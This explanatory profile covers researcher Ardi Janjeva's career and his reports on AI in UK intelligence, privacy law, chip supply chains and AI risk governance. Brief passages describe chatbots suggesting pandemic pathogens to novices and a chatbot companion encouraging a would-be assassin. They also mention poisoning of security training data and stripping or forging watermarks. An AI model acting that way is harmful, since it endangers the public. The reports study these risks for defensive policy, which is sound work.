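# Ardi Janjeva's career and research on AI and national security

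## Who is Ardi Janjeva, and what led to the post at the Alan Turing Institute?

Ardi Janjeva is a British researcher who studies how new technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), affects national security. He is a Senior Research Associate at the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a policy research centre at the Alan Turing Institute in London. Earlier he was a Research Fellow at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank also in London. His publications cover the use of AI by intelligence agencies, the risks of AI systems that produce text and images, and the supply of computer chips. He wrote nearly all of them with co-authors.

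Janjeva held the title of Senior Research Associate in early 2026. On 16 February, the online legal research journal LLRX republished an article about AI agents (programs that carry out a series of actions towards a goal) by Janjeva and two Turing colleagues, Carolyn Ashurst and Rick Hennessy, according to its *Day archives* (2026). LLRX's *Author archives* list him with that title beside the article.

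### The two institutes

The Alan Turing Institute is the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The UK government funds it, as the trade site DatacenterDynamics notes in *UK semiconductor ambitions can't succeed without ambitious bilateral partnership with South Korea*. Within the institute, CETaS has the stated mission of informing security policy through research on emerging technology. The institute's Defence and Security Programme supported two 2023 CETaS reports on which Janjeva is first author: *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, written with Mulani and colleagues, and *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI*, written with Harris and colleagues.

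The recommendations in the second of these are addressed to the Home Office, the Cabinet Office, Counter Terrorism Policing, the National Cyber Security Centre, the Electoral Commission, the communications regulator Ofcom and the intelligence agencies, which gives a fair idea of whom CETaS advises. Public money therefore pays for research read mainly by public bodies. Both reports include a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily the institute's. The authors used that freedom in the August 2023 paper, calling the UK "inadequately resilient" to AI risk a few months before the government hosted a global summit on the subject.

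RUSI, founded in 1831, is a charity independent of government. It pays for its research with members' contributions and with grants and contracts from governments, foundations and companies. Its audience overlaps heavily with CETaS's. According to the Alan Turing Institute's biography of Janjeva, he and his co-authors briefed senior policymakers across government on their RUSI research.

### From riots to police technology

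Janjeva earned a first-class degree in Philosophy, Politics and Economics at King's College London, then a master's in International Social and Public Policy at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE). His LSE dissertation, which received a Distinction, compared what British governments said after the waves of rioting in 1981 and 2011.

The Turing biography describes the dissertation neutrally, as an analysis of post-riot narratives. RUSI's *Ardi Janjeva*, a profile page from his time there, is more pointed, saying that the dissertation examined how far each government managed to establish an account of the riots that served policies it had already chosen. That question is more about politics than disorder, because a government that can settle the public explanation of a riot (criminality, say, or poverty, or policing) has largely settled the remedy too.

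He also worked for two smaller organisations. In 2018 he carried out an independent research project for Civitas, a London think tank, on violent crime in the borough of Hackney. For the Next Century Foundation he drafted written statements for United Nations meetings and organised conferences on peacekeeping in the Middle East. According to the profile, he also taught maths and English part-time to primary school children for Civitas Schools. Only the Hackney project is dated, so it is uncertain whether he did the other work before, during or after his master's degree.

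He began at RUSI as a Research Fellow in organised crime and policing, and his work there started to involve technology. It concerned the criminal justice system, particularly how police forces and other bodies were using big data, AI and machine learning (software that finds patterns in data without explicit rules for each case). His wider interests at the time were the law on new policing technology, the history of riots and urban violence in the UK, AI in behavioural public policy, and organised crime in the Western Balkans.

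RUSI now heads its page on Janjeva "Former Research Fellow", but the text below is an early biography, still in the present tense, that describes a specialist in crime and policing. It is more useful than an updated version would be, because later biographies start from AI and national security and leave out Hackney, the Balkans and the Middle East. Janjeva came from social policy and crime, and reached AI because the police had started using it. Someone who read only the later biographies might take him for a technology specialist who moved into security.

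### From RUSI to the Turing

He was at RUSI by 2020, when the institute published a study of AI and UK national security that he co-wrote. By then the subject had widened from police forces to intelligence agencies. According to the Turing biography, he later "formally established" RUSI's Technology and National Security research programme. The early RUSI profile does not mention the programme, which is consistent with it starting later in his time there. The word "formally" may mean that he gave a name and structure to work already under way, but the biography does not make this clear.

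The same biography calls the 2020 study "one of the most in-depth policy assessments" of its subject and says that academic journals, the Financial Times and the BBC have cited his research. The biography's dates and titles are reliable enough, but its praise deserves less weight, because biographies of this kind usually start from the subject's own draft and an employer has good reason to praise its staff.

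Janjeva moved from RUSI to the Turing in July 2022 and kept working on the same subject. The change was small because he had already co-written two RUSI reports in collaboration with CETaS. One was on the future of open-source intelligence, which analysts produce from publicly available information. The other was on what privacy-enhancing technologies would mean for UK surveillance policy. These technologies let an organisation analyse data while revealing less of the personal information in it.

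His first post at CETaS was the more junior one of Research Associate. The author note in the August 2023 paper has that title, and so does the one in the December 2023 report. The promotion to Senior Research Associate therefore came at some point between December 2023 and February 2026. An undated contributor page, CREST's *Ardi Janjeva*, also has the senior title but does not narrow the gap. (CREST is the Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats, a British research centre.)

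The same author notes show that CETaS reports bring together people who would not otherwise write together. For the August 2023 paper, Janjeva worked with a CETaS colleague, Rosamund Powell, and three people attached to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank on extreme risks: Jess Whittlestone, Nikhil Mulani and Shahar Avin. The December team included Alexander Harris and Sarah Mercer from the Turing's defence programme, the Nottingham mathematician Alexander Kasprzyk, and Anna Gausen, then a doctoral student at Imperial College London. Mercer builds and studies AI agents, and Kasprzyk works on classifying geometric shapes. Janjeva trained in politics and social policy, and on teams like these the technical knowledge can come from the co-authors.

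### Three research areas

His Turing biography lists three areas of interest: AI innovation and disruption; intelligence tradecraft and investigatory powers; and emerging technology, political economy and strategy. The August 2023 author note lists the same three.

AI innovation and disruption covers what new AI systems make possible, particularly for hostile users. It includes both 2023 reports and a July 2024 briefing paper, *Evaluating Malicious Generative AI Capabilities*, which Janjeva wrote with Mercer, Gausen and Tvesha Sippy. They looked at three kinds of misuse: writing malicious code, drawing people into extremism, and giving instructions for weapons and attacks. For each, they tried to identify "inflection points" at which the risk would rise suddenly rather than gradually. CREST's article *The growing importance of AI evaluation in addressing security risks*, which draws on the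 paper, gives the example of an AI system that can produce sophisticated malware on its own.

Such jumps are hard to forecast because a new capability does harm only if somebody takes it up. Janjeva and his co-authors therefore asked how ready criminals and extremists were to adopt the technology, and what in the wider setting would help or hinder them. They call this a sociotechnical approach, in which the tester examines the model, the people using it and the society around them together. According to the CREST article, written around the time of the Paris AI summit of February 2025, 85.6% of evaluations looked at what models can do, 5.3% at how people interact with them and 9.1% at effects on wider systems. This imbalance makes it plausible that testers were missing things, but does not by itself prove that the neglected parts matter more.

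The area closest to his RUSI work is intelligence tradecraft and investigatory powers. Tradecraft means the working methods of intelligence officers and analysts, and investigatory powers are the legal powers under which British agencies and police intercept communications and collect data. The two are linked because new methods of analysis often raise legal questions as soon as they work. For example, software that can sift millions of public posts changes what an agency can learn about a person without a warrant.

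The third area has the vaguest name. The December 2023 author note is more helpful because its different list of interests includes technology-based alliances and competition between states, and the relationship between technology and economic resilience. In plainer terms, the subject is who makes the things a country's technology depends on, and what happens if they stop selling them.

### Chips and the case for a Korean partnership

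The clearest example is a report on semiconductors, the chips on which all computing depends. CETaS published it on 10 April 2024 after a joint project between the Turing and Chung-Ang University in Seoul. *Semiconductor Supply Chains, AI and Economic Statecraft* (Janjeva, Lee and colleagues, 2024) made 15 recommendations for closer cooperation between the UK and South Korea. Janjeva is first author, followed by Seungjoo Lee, Harish Bhaskaran, Seoin Baek and Hyunjin Lee. Bhaskaran is a professor at Oxford, whose materials department announced the report in *New report on semiconductors*.

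They started from the fact that the UK, unlike the United States, China, the European Union, India and South Korea, was not paying companies to build chip factories. Its strategy of May 2023 put £1 billion over ten years into research and design. They thought that also subsidising factories would not be enough because, as Computer Weekly reported in *Report highlights shortcomings in UK chip plans*, 90% of the later work that makes a chip ready to install still happens in Asia. A chip made in a British factory would probably have to travel there and back.

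So the UK needs partners, and the case for Korea is that its strengths complement Britain's. Britain is strong in chip design and in intellectual property, the designs that other firms license; Arm is the best-known example. Korea's strength is manufacturing, with SK Hynix and Samsung the world's two largest makers of memory chips. Only Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC can make the most advanced processors. Politics also helped, because the two governments had signed the Downing Street Accord in November 2023 and were about to host an AI safety summit together. The authors described a "golden period" in relations.

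China supplies the urgency. Computer Weekly's account of the report includes several separate ways in which Chinese policy could hurt the UK:

- China would compete directly with Britain's young industry in compound semiconductors (chips made from a combination of elements instead of plain silicon), and it already controls much of the gallium and germanium that this industry needs.
- Its drive for self-sufficiency would include designing foreign intellectual property, Arm's included, out of Chinese products.
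- It was likely to sell older types of chip abroad at very low prices, which would tempt British firms into relying on a supplier that might later cut them off.

The UK's weaknesses were partly organisational. Foreign partners had no obvious body to approach about working with the UK on chips, so the paper proposed a National Semiconductor Institute, to open that year. British factories had grown up around particular universities, each with its own methods and products, and their output did not necessarily match what British manufacturers wanted to buy. Design software was so expensive that small firms often outsourced the work and lost the business. To address this, the paper suggested a government-sponsored centre offering design services and training. Its proposed joint projects with Korea also included open-source design tools that use AI.

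They also criticised how the government bought computing power for AI. Graphcore, a Bristol company, made a specialised AI processor that differed from the graphics processors (GPUs) with which Nvidia dominates the market. The authors thought that winning customers away from Nvidia would be "a tall order" for such an unfamiliar product. Yet the government's funding for a new supercomputer specified GPUs, which ruled Graphcore out before the bidding began. The authors also worried that if the national machines contained only GPUs, researchers would develop only the kinds of AI that suit GPUs.

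The argument about design and manufacturing is convincing because it rests on what each country's companies do. The argument about resilience is weaker. Korea is also in Asia, and its factories are exposed to any conflict in the region, so a partnership would spread Britain's dependence among friendlier suppliers without bringing much production home. The recommendation to work with Korea is also unsurprising, since the project was run jointly with a Korean university. The paper concedes that both governments had already declared their good intentions, and that the hard part would be getting universities and companies to act on them.

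CETaS later returned to the subject in a briefing paper on China's push for self-sufficiency in chips and its effects on British and Korean industry. The recommendations are more defensive: detailed contingency plans in case China floods the market with older chips, and a framework for verifying that chips are secure. As in the 2024 proposal, the UK would contribute design and Korea would contribute manufacturing and memory.

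## What did the early reports say about intelligence agencies using AI and public data?

GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, commissioned RUSI to study how AI could serve national security. In the resulting paper, *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security* (April 2020), Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva concluded that AI could save intelligence agencies a great deal of time but could not replace human judgement in any of the uses they had found.

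Alexander Babuta was a RUSI Research Fellow working on new technology in policing and national security. Marion Oswald, a legal academic at Northumbria University and a non-practising solicitor, chaired the data ethics committee of West Midlands Police. Janjeva's title in the author note is Research Analyst, so he seems to have become a Research Fellow later.

### What AI could do for the agencies

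The most immediate gain would be in administration. Software could take over routine work in finance, recruitment and background checks, and search an agency's own records for signs that staff had misused a database. In cyber security, AI could learn what normal traffic on a network looks like and react at once to anything unusual, whereas older antivirus programs mostly recognise attacks that have already been catalogued.

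For intelligence analysis, the authors preferred the term "augmented intelligence", meaning AI that supports human analysts and leaves the judgement to them. It could transcribe and translate intercepted speech, identify speakers, or pick out the important moments in hours of video. It could also filter the material agencies collect in bulk so that analysts see only the most relevant part. To illustrate rapid progress in language, the authors cited GPT-2, an OpenAI model from February 2019 that could write coherent paragraphs.

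They were much more doubtful about using AI to predict what a particular person will do, which put them at odds with official plans. After the 2017 attacks in London and Manchester, MI5 and counterterrorism police wanted to make more use of data to spot dangerous people. Lord Anderson, who reviewed their progress in 2019, wrote that behavioural analytics "is here to stay".

Studies since the 1950s had mostly found that statistical forecasts beat unstructured professional judgement. Babuta and colleagues acknowledged this, but answered that an average accuracy rate can mislead about any single person, and that assessments of violence risk had worked better when they left some room for professional judgement. Terrorism is even harder to predict, because there have been few attackers for a model to learn from and they have no common profile. Babuta and colleagues also cited a large competition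 to predict how people's lives would turn out, in which the best machine-learning entries only slightly beat a simple benchmark. They concluded that predicting individual behaviour with AI was "neither feasible nor desirable".

This is convincing for terrorism, which most of the evidence concerns. It may not hold for all the other uses they listed, such as spotting a disloyal employee, because an agency has years of records of how its own staff normally behave. The alternative they recommended is also close to prediction, since a system that flags some people's data for human review has to estimate who is more likely to matter. An analyst with little time may never look at the rest. The authors saw part of this danger and warned that software might screen out relevant details of a case because they had not been statistically significant in the past.

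### Threats, and a forecast that has aged

The report said that hostile states and criminals would use AI too, and divided the threats into digital, political and physical ones. The digital threats included malware that keeps changing its recognisable features to escape detection, and fraudulent messages that software tailors to each victim. An attacker could also tamper with a security system's training data so that it learned, for example, to treat one kind of malware as harmless.

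The main political threat was the deepfake, an AI-made or AI-altered recording of something that never happened. During the 2019 general election campaign, the research organisation Future Advocacy and the artist Bill Posters made one as a warning. It showed Boris Johnson and Jeremy Corbyn endorsing each other for prime minister. Experts could still identify such fakes in 2020, but perhaps not before people had voted. Janjeva returned to deepfakes in later work. Physical attacks using drones or hijacked driverless cars, for example, seemed less pressing, although the spread of internet-connected devices would give attackers more targets.

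All this concerned narrow AI, which performs one kind of task. General AI, with the reasoning and adaptability of a human brain, was widely agreed to be "many decades away" if it was possible at all. There is no such agreement in late 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, gives forecasts of when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting) said 2047.

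The AI Futures Project, a research group, expects much faster progress. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened its forecasts only slightly. By the Q3.5 update in November, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. These milestones differ from each other and from the one in the RUSI paper, but "many decades" looks roughly defensible on the slower forecasts and badly wrong on the faster ones.

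### How far readers can check the 2020 findings

The researchers consulted police forces, companies, academics and civil society groups, but most of their material came from confidential interviews and focus groups within the national security community. They did not say how many people took part, and warned that they could not always name a source for a finding. They also removed or reworded some passages after consulting "project partners", and said that the changes did not affect the conclusions.

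Readers can therefore check some parts of the paper much better than others. The legal sections cite court cases and the section on prediction cites published research, which anyone can look up. Readers have to trust the paper's account of what the agencies wanted from AI and which concerns their staff raised. They also have to trust the assurance about the missing passages, since nobody outside the project can compare the two versions.

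GCHQ was the client, which is a reason to treat the findings with caution but not to dismiss them. The doubts about prediction would have been unwelcome to an agency eager to buy such systems. The policy advice would have been easier for GCHQ to accept. Babuta and colleagues recommended new guidance for the security sector and regular internal checks, within the existing system of oversight, and warned that "excessive layers of oversight" could stifle innovation. But they also asked for overseers to have enough money and technical expertise, which would make the existing system stricter in practice.

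### Intelligence from public sources

Two years later, Janjeva turned from secret data to public data in *The Future of Open Source Intelligence for UK National Security* (Janjeva, Harris and Byrne, 2022). Alexander Harris was a Research Associate in the Turing's Defence and Security programme, and Joe Byrne was a Research Fellow in RUSI's open-source intelligence team. The three interviewed 34 people from government, law enforcement, companies, universities and civil society between January and March 2022, and reviewed recent literature. They argued that the government was doing plenty of open-source work but had no coherent way of organising it.

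This study is easier to check than the GCHQ one. Its notes identify each interview by date and by an anonymous code for the speaker's sector, so a reader can tell a police officer's claim from a company's. Because the study was unclassified, it could not cover in depth what the agencies could already do.

Russia invaded Ukraine while the research interviews were under way. On 24 February, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies followed traffic-jam alerts on Google Maps as a Russian column moved from Belgorod towards the border. Helped by a tip from a commercial satellite company, they recognised the attack before it was widely known. Janjeva and his co-authors inferred that governments now needed better reasons for keeping intelligence secret, because the public could see an invasion coming at about the same time as officials. But satellite pictures of tanks could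 not show whether Russia meant to attack or only to gain leverage in negotiations. Secret collection was still needed to answer such questions, and could concentrate on them if analysts got the rest from public sources.

Government departments disagreed about what counted as public data. Most people would include a social media post of a tank on a train, but they disagreed about expensive commercial satellite images and data from the dark web. The Ministry of Defence's latest published definition dated from 2011. Departments also argued over who "owned" the work, and two that both collected satellite images might find that they needed different kinds when they tried to cooperate.

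Habit made the problem worse, as interviewees described meetings in which discussion swung towards whatever was marked "secret", although the marking often reflects how sensitive a source is rather than how good the information is. Agencies had spent decades learning how to test a human informant's claims but had no equally established method for checking a video found online. One government interviewee suggested that open-source work might receive as little as 1% of the funding for classified sources while providing between 35% and 90% of intelligence. Such a wide range from one person is weak evidence, and the paper said that departments needed better figures.

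Their recommendations would spread open-source skills across government:

- The Cabinet Office should promote open-source intelligence as a core discipline, and departments should support its new platform, INDEX, for finding and sharing open-source material.
- Existing defence and intelligence training bodies should create a general course for staff across government.
- The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council should explain when officials need legal authority to collect public data.
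- New money should go mainly to departments that do not already bear the costs of secret work.
- The Foreign Office and Defence Intelligence should publish short open-source briefings for the public.

Some commentators, mostly abroad, wanted a single open-source agency instead. Janjeva and colleagues thought this was premature because a separate agency could cut open-source work off from the other kinds of intelligence that analysts should combine it with. The worry is reasonable, but they gave the idea only a paragraph and did not compare this risk with the obvious one in their own plan, which relied on cooperation between departments that had so far cooperated poorly.

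The government does not appear to have replied to the paper publicly, but it did go ahead with INDEX. techUK (2023), the technology industry's trade association, published an article that January about the launch, which a firm called PUBLIC had helped the Cabinet Office carry out. The platform was already under development when the three authors endorsed it, so they cannot be credited with it. The Cabinet Office's *Joint Data Analysis Centre (JDAC)* page describes a team that combines open-source intelligence with data from government, industry and universities. The three authors wanted this kind of integration, but the page does not connect it to their paper.

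One of their arguments for using public sources was that human rights law requires officials to try an ordinary search engine before a more intrusive covert method, if the search would find the same information. This makes sense for a single fact, but it is harder to apply when software combines thousands of public facts about one person, which can reveal things that none of them reveals alone. They accepted that privacy law still applies to such analysis but did not work out how.

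### Privacy when a machine does the reading

The GCHQ study had already set out the disagreement behind this. Suppose an agency holds a million messages and software picks out a hundred for an analyst. On one view, this protects privacy because no person will read the other 999,900, and a more accurate filter picks out fewer innocent people's messages. In a 2019 case brought by the campaign group Liberty, the government similarly argued that there was no "meaningful" intrusion until somebody selected data for examination. Liberty called this position "dangerous and artificial".

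The opposing view is that the intrusion lies in collecting, storing and processing the messages, whoever or whatever reads them. The European Court of Human Rights has long tended towards this view. Some critics go further and say that an algorithm intrudes more than a simple keyword search because it can build a profile of a person. AI also makes it worthwhile for an agency to examine material it would once have left alone for lack of staff or suitable tools. If the software makes a mistake, agency staff may intrude on the wrong person's life.

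Babuta and colleagues did not choose a side, but they rejected the assumption that automated analysis is inherently less intrusive. They also found that official approval focused on collecting data, although much of the intrusion might depend on what an agency did with the data afterwards. They therefore wanted agencies to reassess the intrusion whenever they applied AI to data they already held, and to watch for the combined effect of several systems feeding into one another.

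*Implications of Emerging Privacy Enhancing Technologies for UK Surveillance Policy* (2022) examined how these technologies could help the intelligence agencies. Homomorphic encryption, for example, lets a computer calculate with data without decrypting it. The Turing published the report, which George Balston wrote with Oswald, Harris and Janjeva. They consulted the intelligence agencies, academics and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, which oversees the agencies' use of surveillance powers.

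They found three promising uses: requesting and acquiring data, training AI systems securely, and sharing data for purposes other than live operations. The technologies might make intelligence work less intrusive, but an agency had to be clear about why it was using one, because the legal considerations depended on the motive. For example, when an agency searches a company's customer records, one arrangement could protect the public by preventing the agency from seeing other customers' records, while another could protect the investigation by preventing the company from learning whom the agency was looking for. They also warned against using these tools before the organisations involved had enough trust in them, and said that each organisation should keep enough knowledge and control of the analysis to remain accountable for it.

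*Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (Janjeva, Calder and Oswald, 2023) examines the gap between collecting data and analysing them, and offers a framework for deciding whether a particular automated analysis is proportionate. It was published in May, after Janjeva had moved to CETaS. His co-author Muffy Calder is a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow.

When a measure limits a fundamental right, English courts ask whether its aim is important enough, whether the measure is rationally connected to that aim, whether something less intrusive would do, and whether the measure strikes a fair balance between the individual and the community. Some of the specialists interviewed used "necessity" to mean the importance of the aim, while others used it to mean the lack of a less intrusive alternative, so two people could agree that a measure was necessary and mean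 different things.

The fourth question is especially awkward for AI, because software can affect huge numbers of people very slightly. In 2020 the Court of Appeal considered this in a case against South Wales Police, which had scanned the faces of passers-by. The court held that a negligible effect on one person did not carry more weight because others were affected too: "It is not a question of simple multiplication." Critics replied that such a system places a whole crowd under surveillance, and that this is missed when each face is considered separately. The authors called the matter unsettled, but pointed out that the law on investigatory powers already requires special care with bulk datasets because most of the people in them are of no interest to the agencies.

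Their framework consists of questions about the datasets, the results, human inspection, tool design, data management, and time and resources. The answers depend on the case. For example, medical records are more sensitive than the electoral register whatever the software does with them, and an imminent attack may justify a method with more false alarms than a long investigation would. They also recommended monitoring the cumulative effect of connected systems, as the 2020 paper had, and finding a way to measure whether a system that intrudes now might reduce intrusion later.

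The framework supplements the existing approval process rather than replacing it, which makes it easier to adopt but limits what it can do. The report cited other scholars' warning that assessments made in advance can reinforce the assumptions behind a policy. Its structured questions were meant to challenge those assumptions. An agency that wants a tool could still answer the questions in its own favour, so the framework's effectiveness depends largely on whether independent overseers, who were also among its intended users, ask them too.

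Janjeva and colleagues drew on interviews and focus groups with only 14 people, plus their own earlier work with agencies and overseers. They acknowledged that the sample was small and underrepresented academics and people without practical experience. This matters most for their findings on public opinion. Some interviewees thought that people's expectations of privacy might gradually shift as algorithms became part of daily life, but they were mostly officials and lawyers guessing about the public's views. Janjeva, quoted in the University of Glasgow's *UofG researcher co-authors report on privacy intrusion and national security* (2023), called for more surveys asking the public how intrusive they found automated analysis in different situations.

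## What did the 2023 reports advise the UK government to do about AI risk?

Three months after the privacy study, Janjeva turned from the agencies' own use of AI to the risks AI posed to the whole country. In August 2023, CETaS and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) published a briefing paper he wrote with Nikhil Mulani, Rosamund Powell, Jess Whittlestone and Shahar Avin. A longer CETaS report on generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound, video or code) followed on 15 December. Both teams wanted the government to know much more about what AI companies were building before the public started using it. On whether developers should need a licence, the August team asked only for further study.

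Janjeva and colleagues thought the government was sending mixed signals. Its white paper on AI promised a "pro-innovation" approach that would not stifle investment, while the prime minister was raising AI safety in foreign policy. They attributed this to the lack of a clear, agreed way to sort the risks, and proposed one. According to CLTR's *Paper launch*, delay could allow AI to do widespread harm, or allow fear of AI to put people off using it, so that the UK missed out on the benefits.

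### A grid of stages and goals

The authors divided the life of an AI system into three stages. While developers design, train and test it, they may use personal data without consent, let someone steal the model, consume a lot of energy, or produce dangerous abilities they did not intend. Once the system is in use, it can fail somewhere critical, such as a hospital, or someone can misuse it. Over the longer term, AI can do harm without any single system failing. It may displace workers, entrench discrimination, degrade public debate, encourage an arms race between states, or concentrate wealth in a few companies.

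At each stage the government can try to see what is happening, promote good practice, and offer incentives or enforce rules. These goals support each other, because officials who know what a model can do will write better guidance, and clear guidance gives a regulator something to enforce. Crossing the stages with the goals gives nine cells, which the authors filled with 25 possible measures:

| Stage | Visibility | Best practice | Incentives and enforcement |
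|---|---|---|---|
| Design, training and testing | Model reporting; outside audits; contact with industry bodies | Risk management guidelines; design standards; training methods that protect privacy | Assurance services; research funding; licensing or registration |
| Deployment and use | Incident sharing; rewards for finding flaws | Checks before release and monitoring after it; public demonstrations and citizens' assemblies | Red lines; export controls; legal liability |
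| Long-term spread | Measuring job losses; tracking AI progress worldwide; surveying public opinion | Watermarking; competition-law exemptions for safety work; public sector skills | Investment screening; public computing power; "windfall clauses" on the biggest companies |

In one of the paper's examples of misuse, somebody repurposes a drug-discovery model to design toxins. Before release, the developer would report the model's purpose and test results to the government, and an outside auditor would check whether the model could help make toxins. Design standards would define which results were safe enough, and a licensing authority, if there were one, could refuse permission.

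After release, the company would monitor how people used the model, and researchers could earn rewards for reporting ways around its safeguards. The risk of having to pay damages would give the company a reason to fix those weaknesses. Over the longer term, officials would watch for similar models abroad, and an exemption from competition law would let rival companies warn each other about shared flaws. The government could also block a hostile buyer from acquiring the developer.

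For this risk, the measures in the top row matter most, because later ones can do little once the wrong person has a copy of the model. This fits the report's rule that governments should act where a risk first arises. The report applied the rule especially to general-purpose models, whose uses are too varied for sector regulators to foresee them all. The rule is less helpful for job losses, which depend on what thousands of employers do with a system that may be working as intended.

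### Reporting, watermarks and red lines

Under the proposal for model reporting, developers would tell the government what a model was for, how much computing power and what data were used to train it, and how it performed in tests. Officials across government could look up this information in a central register. The authors also wanted incidents collected systematically, because a failure may look like a fluke until several companies report the same one. For the most advanced models and the most sensitive uses, they recommended impact assessments before release and monitoring afterwards, with industry and civil society helping to design both.

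In August, Janjeva and his colleagues were hopeful about watermarking, which hides a signal in AI-made content so that software can recognise it later. They asked the government to coordinate work on it and suggested small pilot projects. In the December report, they were much more doubtful. Paraphrasing can remove a watermark from text, and researchers at the University of Maryland had both removed watermarks from AI images and added them to human-made ones. One remedy was to build watermarking into the chips that run AI models, but chipmakers and many governments would have to cooperate. If the marks could not survive ordinary editing, they warned, "a broken watermarking system might be worse than no watermarks at all". They still expected watermarks to catch cruder attempts at deception.

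The proposed "red lines" concerned AI agents, which Janjeva wrote about again in 2026. In August, he and his co-authors advised the government to rule out AI agents in critical infrastructure and to explain why people must stay in control of the power supply and the nuclear deterrent. They also suggested forbidding AI systems from taking irreversible actions without direct human approval. For agents that the security agencies might use themselves, the December report recommended keeping a person involved, recording every action and decision, and writing down the worst thing the system could do.

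### The argument over licensing

The August paper asked the government to explore licensing, registration and legal liability as ways of holding developers responsible. Licensing would be the strictest, since developers would need permission to proceed. Registration would only require companies to tell the government who was training the most sophisticated language models, and whether their use might break export controls or other laws. The paper compared this to the registration of companies, and of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Legal liability would make developers pay for harm after it occurred. The paper cited a proposed EU directive that would make it easier for victims to prove that an AI system had caused their loss.

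They conceded that licensing "could take many years to develop and implement" and suggested registration as a first step. According to CMS Law-Now, a law firm's news service, a Commons committee wanted faster action and warned that unless the UK introduced AI legislation that November, other laws such as the EU's AI Act might become the standard by default.

There are stronger objections to licensing than delay. Large companies can absorb the cost of getting a licence more easily than new ones, so licensing could protect the few firms whose dominance the authors worried about elsewhere in the paper. The government would also have to decide which models needed a licence. An obvious test, and one the authors suggested, is the computing power used in training. But they had also warned against judging models by their size or cost because future models might learn more from less, and a computing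 threshold would have the same problem.

A British licence would also do little about models that people can download from abroad. Meta's LLaMA model leaked in early 2023. Within a month, according to the December report, outside programmers had added the training it lacked, and one person with a powerful laptop could adapt it in an evening.

The best reply to objections to licensing is that the alternatives depend heavily on goodwill. According to the August report, governments found it easier to welcome voluntary promises from AI companies partly because the companies had far more money and expertise. Registration seems a sensible place to start because it is cheap and would show officials how many developers a licence would affect, but it would not stop anyone from training a dangerous model.

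### Why they did not rank the risks

The paper came out in August 2023, during a dispute about which AI risks should take priority. In May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had published a statement in which prominent AI scientists warned of human extinction. Other researchers thought such warnings drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination. The paper did not take a side, and said its framework "does not aim to directly quantify or compare risks with one another".

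Their reasons were mostly practical. AI researchers do not agree on the main danger, whereas climate scientists broadly do, even when they disagree about remedies. Ministers who waited for agreement might do nothing, or follow whoever was loudest, which often meant the companies. They also noted that AI researchers had voiced similar fears, including loss of control, as early as 1972, and that people worried about the distant future had never found much common ground with those worried about the present. A future risk for one group may already be harming another.

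The choice made the collaboration easier, since CLTR focuses on extreme risks and CETaS must also advise on everyday security. It also suits many of the measures, because an auditor can test the same model for racial bias and check whether it provides help with weapons, and a register is useful whichever danger turns out to be worse.

Neither the 25 measures nor the nine headline recommendations are ranked by priority, though a government cannot do everything at once. Some of the measures also conflict. Public computing power would loosen the big companies' hold on AI, but it would also let more people train powerful models, so the authors wanted strict controls on access. Whether to provide it depends on which danger seems worse. The framework oddly left out estimates of severity, which the authors called "vital" elsewhere in the paper for relating risks to one another and judging urgency.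 A rough ranking, with the disagreements marked, would have been more useful to a minister with a limited budget.

### Generative AI, by malice and by accident

For the December report, Janjeva, Alexander Harris, Sarah Mercer, Alexander Kasprzyk and Anna Gausen consulted more than 50 experts from government, universities, companies and civil society. They held most of the interviews and focus groups between June and September 2023, then ran a closed workshop on terrorism in October. They acknowledged that nobody on the team had dedicated legal expertise.

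They sorted malicious uses into digital, physical and political categories, much as the 2020 RUSI paper had. In most cases generative AI made existing crimes faster and larger in scale rather than creating new ones. They also thought attackers would benefit sooner than defenders, because a chatbot's mistake does little harm to a fraudster but could cause an intelligence agency to miss a plot.

The experts agreed most clearly about fraud. Scammers had usually had to choose between sending a few convincing messages and many poor ones, but AI would let them send convincing messages in bulk. It would also help unskilled hackers improve. The team's main long-term worry about cyber security was that AI might produce attacks that even the best hackers had never thought of, though this was uncertain.

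The physical risks included AI helping people with weapons. In an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students with no scientific training spent an hour with chatbots, which suggested four germs that might cause a pandemic and explained how to obtain them. Janjeva and his co-authors answered that handling such material takes specialised practical skill, and that a novice may not know what to ask or whether the answer is right.

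They were similarly cautious about radicalisation. A court had just sentenced Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into Windsor Castle with a crossbow intending to kill the Queen after a chatbot "companion" had encouraged him. Yet the experts and earlier research suggested that radicalisation usually begins with a trusted human contact, so extremists might find AI more useful for making propaganda than for recruiting. Disinformation was the political risk that interviewees raised most often. The team thought AI would help more with producing false material than with spreading it.

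The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* uses the same three categories and reaches similar conclusions. Officials expected digital risks to be the most likely and to have the greatest impact up to 2025. They said unskilled attackers would "almost certainly" manage attacks that had once been beyond them, a firmer judgement than the CETaS team's.

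The December report's more distinctive argument was that security officials should also treat accidents involving AI as a risk. UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights unintended risks to national security in generative AI* led with this point. The team used the term "improper AI adoption" for the use of AI where it is unsuitable, often for fear of missing out. For example, even if a power company kept AI away from its controls, its staff and suppliers might use chatbots to draft documents that later affected those controls, and any resulting errors would be hard to trace. The team cited the Post Office scandal as a precedent, in which faith in faulty accounting software led to the prosecution of more than 700 postmasters.

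Many interviewees thought accidents were a bigger threat than hostile states or lone attackers. This is informed opinion, and the team had no way to test it. The argument is still persuasive for infrastructure, where a blackout does the same damage whatever its cause. It is weaker for what the authors called "day-to-day injustices" in public services. These matter a great deal, but a specialist regulator may handle them better than a security agency, and calling them security risks could give secretive bodies a role in ordinary administration.

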